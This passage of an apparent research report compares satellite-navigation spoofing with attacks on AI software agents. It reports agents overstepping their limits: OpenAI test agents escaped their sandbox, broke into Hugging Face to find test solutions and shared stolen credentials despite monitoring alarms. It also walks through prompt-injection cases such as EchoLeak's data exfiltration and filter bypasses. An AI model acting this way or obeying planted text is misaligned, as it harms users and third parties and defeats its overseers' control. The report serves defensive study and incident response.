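The case remains unresolved because Iran has the aircraft, the United States has whatever data the drone transmitted before contact ended, and both governments have reasons to withhold their evidence. Iran gained prestige from its claim, and the United States had good reason not to confirm a weakness in its drones.

### How operators have adapted

Most ships and aircraft have gone back to older instruments. JMIC told crews to compare the satellite position with radar ranges, visual bearings and the depth under the ship, and to put more people on the bridge. The National reported that Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency has urged ships to make sure they can navigate without GPS. Pilots use inertial navigation and ground transmitters, and sometimes disconnect the aircraft's clocks from GPS.

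Some attack drones now operate without satellite navigation to avoid jamming and false signals. ERR describes Ukrainian drones that a pilot steers from about 20 kilometres away through a trailing optical fibre, which radio signals cannot jam or falsify. Russia now uses fibre-optic drones as well. Other Ukrainian drones match camera images against stored terrain data and attack targets almost 500 kilometres from their operators. Cloud, snow and open water, all common on the way to the Baltic ports, presumably make this matching harder. According to Gaur, UNIDIR researcher Federico Mantellassi told UN News that jamming is also a main justification for weapons that select their own targets. Dealing with false positions can therefore mean letting the machine make more decisions itself.

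Faragher expects smart antennas, which filter out false signals, to be the long-term solution once they become cheaper. But civil equipment changes slowly. In UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026), Humphreys says that many ships, and every airliner's built-in GPS receiver, still use only the original civil signal, which he calls 15 years out of date.

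A few dates give an idea of how long adaptation takes. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup published its recommendations about a year after severe spoofing of airliners began, and Hay was still warning in 2026 that the false alarms were becoming normal. In the spring of 2026, an Estonian colonel said his country had advised Ukraine to choose other attack routes, according to Forsal.pl, but drones were still crossing into Estonia on 27 November. Public accounts of fibre-optic control and terrain matching describe the result but rarely include when a unit first met the problem or how many drones it lost before the change.

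### Attacks that leave no record

Field records show how far one false signal can spread beyond its target, which experiments would hardly have revealed. Interference aimed at drones has set off terrain warnings in airliners, put false ships on other ships' charts and coincided with a government crisis in Latvia. It has also gone on long enough for pilots to get used to it, which could not happen in a trial lasting an afternoon.

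However, almost all the spoofing in these records was noticed because it caused visible errors. Analysts find ships that appear to sail across deserts, and pilots report maps that jump. People who use false signals to protect a port or a base have little need to hide them, so this kind of spoofing is easy to find and makes up most of the recorded cases. An adversary who wanted one particular ship to drift a few kilometres off course would avoid these signs. Faragher told Lloyd's List that Iran had been accused for years of luring individual ships into its waters this way.

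If such an attack succeeded, incident records would probably list it as a navigational error. According to Windward, the tanker *Front Eagle* collided with another tanker off the United Arab Emirates on 17 June 2025, hours after severe interference with its navigation, and its owner blamed an unspecified navigational error. Nothing published shows that anyone manipulated the ship, but a successful manipulation might have left much the same account. Ships in the so-called shadow fleets also tend not to report even physical attacks, according to the International Maritime Organization, cited in *Attacks on ships in Strait of Hormuz 'could be higher'* (Shehadi, 2026).

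The absence of quiet attacks from the records is therefore not evidence that they are rare. To estimate how many occur, investigators would have to take a random sample of ships whose tracks look normal and compare those tracks with coastal radar or satellite images, which do not depend on the ships' own receivers.

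## Reported cases of manipulated software agents

Software agents do not broadcast their position as aircraft and ships do, so nobody can count how many have been manipulated. The public record consists of individual reports and a few scans of the web for planted text. In some reports, researchers show that a trick works on a real product, and the vendor fixes the flaw before any known abuse. Others describe hostile text found on a live web page or in a piece of software, but no victim has come forward. A few document harm, such as a stolen account.

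In some incidents with AI tools, the adversary takes over the software instead of tricking an agent. On 29 October 2026, the marketplace of the code editor Cursor offered a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). Anyone who installed it was running the adversary's code.

### EchoLeak

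Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their e-mails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could extract confidential data from it by sending one e-mail. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from Aim Labs' published account.

The attacker's e-mail was worded as an ordinary business request to its recipient, so Microsoft's injection classifier did not block it. It stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question and the search retrieved it along with internal documents. Copilot followed the instructions planted in the e-mail and wrote confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot had no permission to send e-mails, but the employee's program automatically requested the image from that address, which sent the data out.

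The attack also bypassed two more safeguards. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. The chat window loaded images only from approved addresses, so the attack used an approved Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside pages on request.

Copilot could read everything the employee could, so all of that was at risk. The employee would have noticed a broken image at most, and the planted text included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the e-mail.

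Aim Labs reported the flaw in January, Microsoft finished repairing its servers in May, and the details became public in June. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips such links and images from incoming outside mail, and that Microsoft reportedly added an option to keep external messages out of some of Copilot's searches. These changes limit what planted text can reach or do, but do not make the model better at recognising it.

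Researchers found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, and Microsoft fixed it before any known abuse. Reddy and Gujral call it a "real-world" exploit because it worked on a product in everyday use, but they report no evidence that anyone used it against a customer. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reported Microsoft's statement that no attacker had accessed sensitive data. The reliability of that statement depends on how long Microsoft kept Copilot's answers and whether it searched them for suspicious image addresses.

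The EchoLeak attack was less new than the headlines suggested. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* called it a world first because the victim did not have to click on anything.

### Coding agents

The makers of the coding assistant Cline used an agent to sort bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Whenever anyone opened a report, an automated job started Anthropic's model Claude with access to the code and a broad set of tools. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an instruction in a report's title could make the agent run commands, which an adversary could use to steal the keys for publishing new versions of Cline. The faulty configuration dated from 21 December 2025.

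On 17 February 2026, somebody used a stolen key to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate autonomous agent. The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) reports that this version was available for about eight hours and downloaded roughly 4,000 times. Cline's maintainers then released a clean version, revoked the key and added a way of publishing that does not need a stored key. A researcher at Endor Labs judged the damage low, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background program.

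The unauthorised release puts Cline among the cases of confirmed harm, but the agent's part in it is unproven. The theft fits the route Khan described, but keys also leak in other ways, and The Hacker News reports that it is unclear who was responsible. The log of the bug-sorting job could settle the question by showing whether a report with a planted instruction came in before the theft. The agent only needed to read and label bug reports, but it could also run commands that put releases at risk.

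In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported on a file of instructions, left among someone's downloads, meant to make OpenAI's coding agent Codex install malware. The account that covered the tampered extension also describes this file as a lure, so it counts as hostile text with no known victim. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports another such case, in which the software library jqwik printed a hidden instruction telling coding agents to delete tests written with it. Hackaday describes this as project maintainers striking back at AI coding assistants, and says it is unclear whether any agent obeyed.

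### Meta's support assistant

The clearest case of harm involved direct requests, without hidden text. According to Hackaday's summary of reporting by 404 Media, people asked Meta's customer service assistant to change the contact e-mail on accounts that were not theirs, including those of Barack Obama and the US Space Force. When the assistant asked for a confirmation code, they persuaded it to go ahead without one. They also used a VPN, which hides a user's location, to appear close to the account's owner, so Meta's account protection was not triggered.

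This was manipulation, because the assistant acted on a false claim of ownership and the protection system on a false location. It was not prompt injection in the sense used here, since the attackers were users talking directly to the assistant. Meta had given the assistant authority to change addresses and passwords, and evidently nothing outside the model enforced the code. Hackaday does not report how long this went on or what Meta changed. An obvious fix would be to have ordinary software check the code before any change takes effect, so that persuading the assistant would not help an attacker.

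### How much planted text is on the web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a public crawl from October 2025, for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions. They reviewed the matches, partly by hand and partly in groups, and found 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Adding results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387.

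Site owners had planted 78% of these instructions on their own sites, and only about 1% were in visitors' comments or posts. Most were copies. Just 54 templates account for 95% of the total, and the commonest one, which demands random numbers, appears 3,504 times. About 70% of the instructions are in parts of a page that a browser does not display. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them by apparent purpose, and some have more than one:

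| What the planted text tries to do | Instructions | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the agent, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make an AI visitor reveal itself | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the agent's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
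| Obtain secrets or the agent's own instructions | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing planted instructions, in 5,200 trials, to test whether the instructions work. Smaller models followed them in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. The rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, which shows, for example, that a sentence comes from a hidden comment. At the highest rate, an agent reading pages at random would find and follow an instruction about once in 1.6 million pages. With the structure intact, it would do so at most once in 11 million pages. The result would usually be a spoiled summary.

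That estimate is a poor guide to targeted attacks, in which the adversary chooses a page that the agent is likely to visit. The scan also could not find well-disguised text. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions they found were open attempts to replace the agent's task, but they had searched largely for phrases of that kind. The EchoLeak e-mail, which read like office correspondence, might not have matched any of those phrases. As quoted by trackr.live, they call their count a lower bound that may miss obfuscated or non-English text.

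Google ran a similar search on several monthly crawls of two to three billion pages each. Gemini classified the matches and people checked the results. Most matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection. The real injections were mainly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. Google found few attempts to steal data and no significant number of advanced attacks. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no counts, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands.

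Security companies report a somewhat more hostile web from their own monitoring. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, described twelve cases, including pages designed to make agents send money or delete databases. The most elaborate was a scam advertisement with 24 separate injection attempts, all meant to get an automated ad checker to approve it. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* adds ten more examples, including attempted financial fraud.

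In Unit 42's data, 28.6% of the planted instructions were meant only to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% were meant to destroy data. Unit 42 rates severity by the intended effect, so a one-line instruction to delete a database counts as critical even if no agent that visits the page has a database to delete. All these findings are hostile or mischievous text with no known victim. Unit 42 calls the scam advertisement the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review, but also says it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad checker.

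### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents can also behave like an adversary's tools when no adversary has tricked them. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into the company's servers, collected credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company did not know which model was responsible, but considered a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed and a freely available one with no restrictions. Under either explanation, somebody would have wanted the break-in.

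OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in a closed environment with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test. They escaped through a flaw in an internal software package server and used credentials that Hugging Face's customers had accidentally exposed online. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) takes its count from METR, a research institute that reviewed the incident. METR also found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised board.

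OpenAI had noticed parts of this earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the internal network. The staff on duty traced the activity to the test and advised that it could continue. After a second alarm on 5 July, OpenAI took the package server offline and removed some of the agents' access, but it resumed the tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July.

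OpenAI linked its agents to the incident at Hugging Face only on 20 July. It had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, then learned that some had already been cancelled. Willison (2026) highlights this detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. An OpenAI server name and an outside storage account also appeared in both companies' investigations. OpenAI then stopped the test, cut the research environment's network access and, by 25 July, had halted all work with the model mainly responsible.

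The best evidence against a planted goal is how early the behaviour began. On 8 May, an agent that could not reach the internet tried to break into the package server because its task depended on files it could not open. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. An outsider would have had very little opportunity to influence either agent, except perhaps through the task material. OpenAI says the later attack also happened because the agents were trying to complete their assigned tasks. It had also trained the main model to be persistent.

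On 10 July, one agent posted 14 stolen credentials on the message board for others to use. An agent that read the board later could have adopted a plan it would not have thought of itself, even though no adversary had written that plan. An adversary with access to the board could presumably have posted instructions in the same way.

### Telling a planted goal from the agent's own

Hugging Face could reconstruct about 17,600 actions, according to its later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). It was lucky to find the agents' own logs on an outside code-running service they had used. These logs contained submissions to the test, which pointed to the agents' goal. Hugging Face's server logs alone would have shown break-ins and stolen credentials, as they would after an ordinary criminal attack.

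To find out where a goal came from, an investigator needs records from the agent's side as well. The log of inputs, outputs and tool calls that David C recommends is a start, but it should also include:

- the source of each input, including tool descriptions, saved notes and messages from other agents
- any intermediate reasoning that the system stores
- the credentials and machine accounts that the agent used
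- the model version, its settings and the safeguards that were switched on

The credentials link an agent to what happened on somebody else's servers, as they did in the case involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends monitoring machine accounts for behaviour like that of "a very fast, very tireless human". Credentials don't show why the agent acted, so the investigator also has to find the first action that did not serve the assigned task and look at what the model had read by then.

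The investigator can then replay the run with and without a suspicious piece of text and calculate

$$\Delta = P(\text{action} \mid \text{text present}) - P(\text{action} \mid \text{text removed})$$

A model's answers vary, so investigators have to replay a case many times, both with and without the suspect input. If an agent sends a customer file to a stranger in 18 of 20 replays with a certain e-mail in its inbox, and in none without it, the e-mail is almost certainly the cause. If the agent also sends the file in 17 of 20 replays without the e-mail, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the task or the model. The replays need the same model version, which the vendor may have withdrawn, and simulated tools, so that the agent doesn't actually send the file again.

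Even a large $\Delta$ does not prove that anyone planted the text. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes a test in which an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 read setup instructions that named a nonexistent software package. The agent published a malicious package, which ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. Removing the instructions might well have prevented this, but the account gives no evidence that an adversary wrote them. The investigator therefore also has to establish who wrote the text, when, and whether it was addressed to an agent.

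The agent's written reasoning may help, but it is weaker evidence than a replay because an agent that has mistaken planted text for its user's request might describe the planted goal as the user's. If the log of what the model read is incomplete, the investigator cannot rule out a planted goal.

### Cases that never become public

Companies decide how much to disclose, and when. In late July, Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasted the two companies' accounts. OpenAI published its 37-page report four weeks later, together with a 91-page outside analysis by METR and Redwood Research. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warning signs of May and June, as well as 19 July, when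 agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents could read 956 stored secrets there. OpenAI's own report covers both, so the public knows of them mainly from OpenAI.

Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Such incidents had evidently happened at several companies before outsiders heard of them.

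Researchers and security companies have reasons to look for striking flaws, since a "first" attracts attention and customers. The number of published flaws also depends on how hard people look. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) gives counts from OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, of 57 security advisories for the workflow tool n8n and 22 for Claude Code. A high count can mean that a product has many flaws, or that its developers find and publish them diligently. Of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks, 28 are coding agents, which partly explains why coding agents dominate the reported cases.

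Coding agents also leave better evidence, because GitHub and the public software registries keep dated records of bug reports and releases that any researcher can read. An office assistant's history is private, and the company may delete it after a few weeks. If somebody had used EchoLeak against a small firm in 2024, the employee would have seen a broken image, and the firm would probably have had no record linking it to an e-mail. The lack of confirmed victims among users of office assistants is therefore only weak evidence that there were none.

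## Experiments on recovery after an alarm

A drone has to keep flying after an alarm, even though the position it relies on may be false. Suppose the delivery drone is two kilometres from its destination, flying at 15 metres a second, when a detector finds that the satellite position no longer fits the other sensors. The drone and its operator then have to:

1. confirm the alarm with a check that uses different data
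2. find out which sensor is false
3. stop using that sensor
4. estimate the position without it, starting from a moment before the attack
5. choose a safe action that the remaining sensors can support
6. decide when to trust the sensor again.

### How far a drone strays without satellites

With only its motion sensors, the drone has to calculate its position by adding up accelerations, and small errors grow quickly. A constant accelerometer error $b$ puts the position off by $\tfrac{1}{2}bt^2$ after $t$ seconds. The gyroscopes, which track the drone's tilt, cause a worse problem. If they drift at a rate $\omega$, the tilt is wrong by $\omega t$, and the software mistakes a growing part of gravity $g$ for sideways acceleration. With an initial speed error $v_0$, and all errors pointing the same way, the position error is

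$$e(t) = v_0 t + \tfrac{1}{2} b t^2 + \tfrac{1}{6} g \omega t^3$$

The table assumes a speed error of 0.1 metres a second, an accelerometer error of 0.02 metres per second squared and a gyroscope drift of 10 degrees an hour.

| Time without satellites | From initial speed | From accelerometer | From gyroscopes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 m | 1 m | 0.1 m | 2 m |
| 30 seconds | 3 m | 9 m | 2 m | 14 m |
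| 1 minute | 6 m | 36 m | 17 m | 59 m |
| 5 minutes | 30 m | 900 m | 2,140 m | 3,070 m |

The destination is 133 seconds away, so the drone would arrive about 380 metres off. If a downward camera measured its speed over the ground to within 0.1 metres a second, the error would be 13 metres. A camera that matched its images of the ground to a map would stop the error from growing.

Other drones can also help a spoofed drone recover its position. In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026), drones with their own absolute position reference recovered their position to within 0.45 metres. Drones without one measured their distances to the others and recovered theirs to within 0.56 metres. Distances alone would not have been enough, because a false signal that shifts every drone by the same amount doesn't change the distances between them.

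### Finding the false sensor

*Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2022) describes DeLorean, a program that takes over once a separate detector has raised an alarm. For each quantity the drone estimates, such as its height or rate of turn, DeLorean measures the change from one time step to the next. If two of these changes within four time steps exceed a limit learned from normal flights, it marks the sensor that supplies that quantity as attacked.

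In 100 simulated missions, DeLorean correctly identified the false sensors 95% of the time on average. Three methods that compare each residual with a limit did so 56 to 62.5% of the time. DeLorean's rule is best suited to sudden jumps. On one drone, the limits for satellite position were 3.4 to 5.2 metres, but an adversary may shift the position gradually, by only centimetres per reading. The rule as described should miss such a drift, although Dash and colleagues also report a successful recovery from a gradually growing error.

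DeLorean keeps using the healthy sensors. For the others, it calculates forward from values stored before the alarm, using a model of the vehicle and the commands the vehicle has received since. It stores these values in windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds, long enough for the detector to detect a slow attack, and discards the window in which the alarm occurs.

The previous window may also contain false data, because an attack can begin late in one window and cause an alarm in the next. This seems to have happened in a simulated test with 15.5-second windows, where the attack began at 10 seconds and the alarm came at 25 seconds. The drone had strayed 3.28 metres and stored false data, but the error was small enough that the drone still recovered.

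An older method, which Dash and colleagues call LQR-O, ignores every sensor after an alarm. They tested it on a real drone with false GPS and accelerometer readings. The drone was supposed to climb to 10 metres but reached 18, because the software had also stopped using the barometer, which was working. It later landed 15 metres from its destination. In a similar flight, DeLorean kept the drone within 1.5 metres of its intended path during the climb.

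Each cell in the next table gives the share of simulated missions completed, then the share that crashed and, where reported, the average delay. PID-Piper, another older method, uses a learned model to correct the commands to the motors.

| Types of sensor attacked | PID-Piper | LQR-O | DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%; 0% | 90%; 0%; 14.5% | 100%; 0%; 2.4% |
| 2 | 20%; 64% | 84%; 0%; 14.7% | 100%; 0%; 3.7% |
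| 3 | 0%; 100% | 84%; 0%; 14.5% | 100%; 0%; 7.8% |
| 4 | 0%; 100% | 82%; 4%; 12.4% | 88%; 4%; 10.3% |
| 5 | 0%; 100% | 82%; 4%; 12.6% | 82%; 4%; 12.6% |

When all five sensor types give false values, DeLorean has no healthy sensor left and does the same as LQR-O. On four real vehicles, DeLorean completed 92 to 94% of missions without a crash, depending on the vehicle. In all these trials, the experimenters added the false values in software instead of using radio or sound.

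### Recovery among buildings

Those tests had no obstacles on the route and counted a mission as complete if the vehicle ended within ten metres of its destination. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) used a harder test, which simulated suburbs, high-rise districts and other surroundings and allowed an error of only five metres. In this test, DeLorean completed about 46% of missions under sudden attacks on one sensor, compared with 100% in its own tests. Of its failures, 81% ended in a collision.

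SpecGuard's recovery controller learns by trial and error in simulation to obey the mission's operating rules while a sensor is false. The researchers wrote twelve such rules as formulas. For example,

$$G(d_t > 5)$$

means that the distance $d_t$ to the nearest obstacle must always exceed five metres. The reward during training depends on how well the drone keeps to each rule, so the drone learns to turn away before it breaks one. When the researchers rewarded it only for whether it had obeyed or broken each rule, it broke rules about 25% of the time even without an attack.

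SpecGuard completed 92.1% of missions under sudden attacks and 90.4% under slow ones. Attacks meant to make it break operating rules succeeded in 13.5% of sudden cases and 14.8% of slow ones. It had no collisions under sudden attacks, even when it failed to reach the destination. The special controller mattered as much as the corrected position. When the researchers corrected the sensor data but kept the drone's normal controller, the drone completed only 45.8% of missions, because that controller overreacts to the remaining errors.

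SpecGuard was also tested on a real drone and a real rover, with 20 missions each. The drone completed 90% of its missions and the rover completed all of its missions, with delays of about 6 to 7% and no collisions. With only 40 missions, the true collision rate could still be as high as 7%. In training and most of the tests, only one type of sensor gave false readings. In 600 simulated missions where GPS and gyroscopes both gave false readings, SpecGuard broke rules in 24%.

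### Switching to a simpler controller

An older design called Simplex adds a backup controller that is simple enough for engineers to verify. A complex controller, perhaps a neural network, normally flies the drone, and a monitor can switch control to the backup when it detects danger. The backup may be able to perform only one manoeuvre. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground by rolling them upright and pulling up.

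The monitor has to switch while the backup can still prevent an accident. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls the states from which it can do so recoverable. For a drone flying towards a wall at speed $v$, with a backup that brakes at a rate $a$, the distance $d$ to the wall must satisfy roughly

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a} + vT + \epsilon$$

where $T$ is the time between checks and $\epsilon$ the possible error in the measured distance. At 15 metres a second, with braking at 5 metres per second squared, ten checks a second and an error of five metres, the monitor has to switch 29 metres before the wall. If the drone calculates that distance from its position and has spent a minute on motion sensors alone, the margin grows to 83 metres. Few city streets offer that much room, so the drone should slow down as soon as its position becomes doubtful.

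Simplex protects well against a neural network that misreads a sticker, but less well against a false satellite signal. In the drone design in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), both controllers receive the same sensor data, so a false position could mislead the backup as well. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states that the original Simplex design covers only faults in the complex controller. To cover spoofing too, the monitor and the backup need a sensor that the adversary cannot affect.

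Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, also protected the backup from hacked software by running the neural network and the safety functions on one chip but in strictly separate environments. In tests on a rover and on a rotating arm that balances a pole, the backup prevented failures caused by the network.

They warn that switching back and forth can itself make a machine unstable. One remedy is to set different limits for leaving the complex controller and returning to it. The drone might switch to the backup 29 metres from a wall but switch back only at 40 metres. *SOTER* (2018), a programming framework tested on a surveillance drone, also includes rules for switching in both directions.

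### Replacing hacked software in flight

If an intruder has taken over part of the drone's software, correcting the sensor data will not help. *Chameleon* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) divides the control software into 12 to 26 parts and trains a small neural network to imitate each one. When a monitor detects that a part has been hijacked, the drone switches that part off and uses its neural network instead. The network does the same job with fixed arithmetic, so it is unlikely to contain the flaw that let the intruder in.

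The Chameleon experiments simulated five missions under attack, each five times. With Chameleon, the vehicle ended an average of 7.8 metres from its destination. The average was 48.2 metres with Gecko, an earlier system that replaces the hijacked part with fixed default values, and 271 metres without protection. Chameleon's averages for the five missions ranged from 5.1 to 9.6 metres, so all five counted as successes under the ten-metre limit but would have failed under SpecGuard's five-metre limit.

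Chameleon counters takeover, and Salehi and Pattabiraman exclude false sensor signals from its scope. A good imitation would respond to a spoofed position just as the original did.

### False alarms and provoked ones

A recovery method also has to be harmless when there is no attack. Dash and colleagues tested this by flying 20 simulated missions per method in a moderate wind. DeLorean started an unnecessary recovery in one mission (5%), and the three residual methods each did so in three or four (15 to 20%). The fourfold reduction that Dash and colleagues report is therefore based on only a few missions. Unnecessary recoveries delayed missions by about 1% on average with DeLorean and by more than 10% with the other methods.

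Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman deliberately triggered false alarms to activate SpecGuard in 500 simulated missions, and SpecGuard broke no operating rules. Salehi and Pattabiraman used Chameleon's imitations in ten missions without an attack. Those missions ended an average of 5.4 metres from their destinations, and 8.9 metres at worst.

How much disruption a false alarm causes depends mostly on the response. The fleet of 1,000 drones in the earlier example had about 360 persistent false alarms a day. If every alarm forces a landing, staff have to collect about 360 drones a day. If each alarm only slows the flight by 10%, a half-hour delivery arrives three minutes late.

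An adversary can exploit the same difference. If a drone always lands when its satellite position looks wrong, anyone with a crude transmitter can stop a delivery and, by choosing where to transmit, decide where the drone lands. The attack doesn't need to be stealthy, since the adversary wants to trigger the alarm. Adversaries exploit a cautious response in a similar way when they use a ghost vehicle to make a car brake hard.

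Gentler responses benefit the adversary less, but they can use more energy. DeLorean used 14 to 22% more battery on real vehicles under attack, because the motors worked harder and the missions took longer. A drone with little spare battery might still have to land early, especially if the adversary triggers several alarms along the route.

### Land, hover, return or continue

Each response needs different information, and the attack may have removed exactly that information.

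| Response | What the drone needs to know | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Land | its height and what is below | it lands on water, on a road or beside the adversary |
| Hover | its speed over the ground | it drifts, and the battery runs down |
| Return | its position and heading | the error grows on the way, or the home position is false |
| Continue | its position, accurately enough for the rest of the route | it flies further into the false signal or delivers to the wrong place |

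With only motion sensors, the delivery drone should land within about half a minute, while its position estimate is still accurate to within 14 metres. A camera that measures speed would let it reach a landing site chosen before the flight. It should not attempt a doorstep delivery, because an error of 13 metres could put the parcel on the neighbour's roof. A camera that matches the ground against a map might let it finish the delivery.

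Hovering is risky if the drone still uses the satellite position. The drone at White Sands was hovering when the false signals moved it. Climbing first can gain time in open country, but it does not help under a bridge or near an airport.

### When to trust the satellites again

DeLorean ends the recovery when its detector no longer reports an attack. This is reasonable after a burst of interference, but an adversary could pause the false signal, wait until the drone is using GPS again, and then resume it.

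Waiting longer before trusting GPS doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the drone's own position estimate drifts and becomes less useful for checking the signal. After a minute on motion sensors, the estimate may be 59 metres off. If the receiver then reports a position 40 metres away from that estimate, the gap could come from either a false signal or drift.

A better test compares GPS with a reference that has not drifted, such as a landmark seen by the camera or a satellite signal with valid authentication tags. The drone should first restart the receiver to clear any false data. It can then give GPS a small weight and increase it while GPS agrees with the reference.

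### Pausing an agent and undoing its work

Pausing a software agent is usually the safest first response to an alarm, because it can stop without falling, unlike a drone in flight. Suppose an office agent that acts every five seconds reads a planted e-mail at 9:00, and a monitor raises an alarm at 9:10. By then the agent has taken 120 actions. The operator should stop further actions but keep the agent's log and working text for the investigation.

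The next step is to revoke the agent's credentials, because pausing the agent does not cancel a password or key that it has already copied elsewhere. For example, stopping one of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face would not have disabled the stolen credentials they had shared.

The operator can then work backwards through the 120 actions. Some are easy to reverse, such as moving an e-mail or editing a document that has a version history. For others the operator can only make amends, for instance by asking for a refund or sending a correction. A few cannot be undone at all:

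- disclosing a secret to someone who has read it
- deleting a file that has no backup
- paying someone who has already withdrawn the money
- publishing software that other people have already run.

Cline's maintainers could revoke the stolen key but could not undo the downloads of the unauthorised version. If 5% of the agent's actions are similarly irreversible, it took six such actions before the alarm. Holding outgoing messages and payments for fifteen minutes would have made most of those six reversible, but it would also have slowed the service.

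An agent's false memories need the same care as the drone's stored positions. Suppose the planted e-mail arrived three weeks ago and the agent has written 60 notes since then, four of them based on that e-mail. Restoring a backup from before the e-mail removes all 60. If the software recorded where each note came from, the operator can delete only the four, an advantage similar to DeLorean's over LQR-O. Deleting selectively works only if the record is complete. If an agent summarises ten notes and one of them is false, the summary is suspect too.

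Comparable measurements for software agents are scarce. AgentDojo and similar benchmarks measure whether an attack succeeds and whether the agent finishes its task, but not how much of the damage an operator could repair afterwards. In a useful experiment, researchers would attack an agent through a planted e-mail, repair its mailbox, files and notes, then compare them with those from an otherwise identical run without the e-mail. They should report how much harm remained, how much legitimate work the repair destroyed and how long the repair took.

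Just as an attacker can provoke a landing by setting off an alarm, anyone who can email an agent can stop its work if one suspicious sentence is enough to pause it. The operator could instead block only sending and payments while the agent continues to read and draft.

### What a person has time to decide

Software has to disconnect the attacked sensor and steady the vehicle by itself, because a person may react too slowly. The fastest control loops in the PX4 autopilot run 400 times a second, as Zhang and colleagues note, so a person who needs one second to react misses 400 cycles. In the real-vehicle trials of Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, an unprotected rover hit an obstacle five seconds after an attack on its gyroscopes began, and an unprotected drone broke its boundary and height limits four seconds after a GPS attack began.

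A person can help with slower decisions, such as whether to give up the delivery or which landing site to use. The operator may have several minutes to decide if the drone has a good camera, and hours for a ship in open water. But one transmitter can affect many drones at once. If 30 drones raise an alarm together and one operator needs 20 seconds for each, the last drone waits ten minutes for a decision. Each drone therefore needs a default action in case nobody answers in time.

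The best time for a software agent to ask a person is before an action that cannot be undone, because the agent can wait for an answer. But more time does not guarantee a better decision. OpenAI's staff had time to examine the first alarm about their agents and still let the test continue.

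## Experiments on updating a policy after an attack

A fallback mode may land a spoofed delivery drone safely, but the same false signal will work again unless engineers change the drone's policy or its limits. Suppose four drones have drifted off course over the same railway yard. The engineers collect the raw receiver data from all four flights and replay it to a drone on a test bench until its software makes the same error, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether a change had fixed it. Then they change the policy or its limits and test the new version on the recorded attack, variants of it and ordinary deliveries. The company installs the new version on a few drones, compares them with the rest of the fleet and extends the release if they perform no worse. It keeps monitoring the logs, since the adversary may respond to the change.

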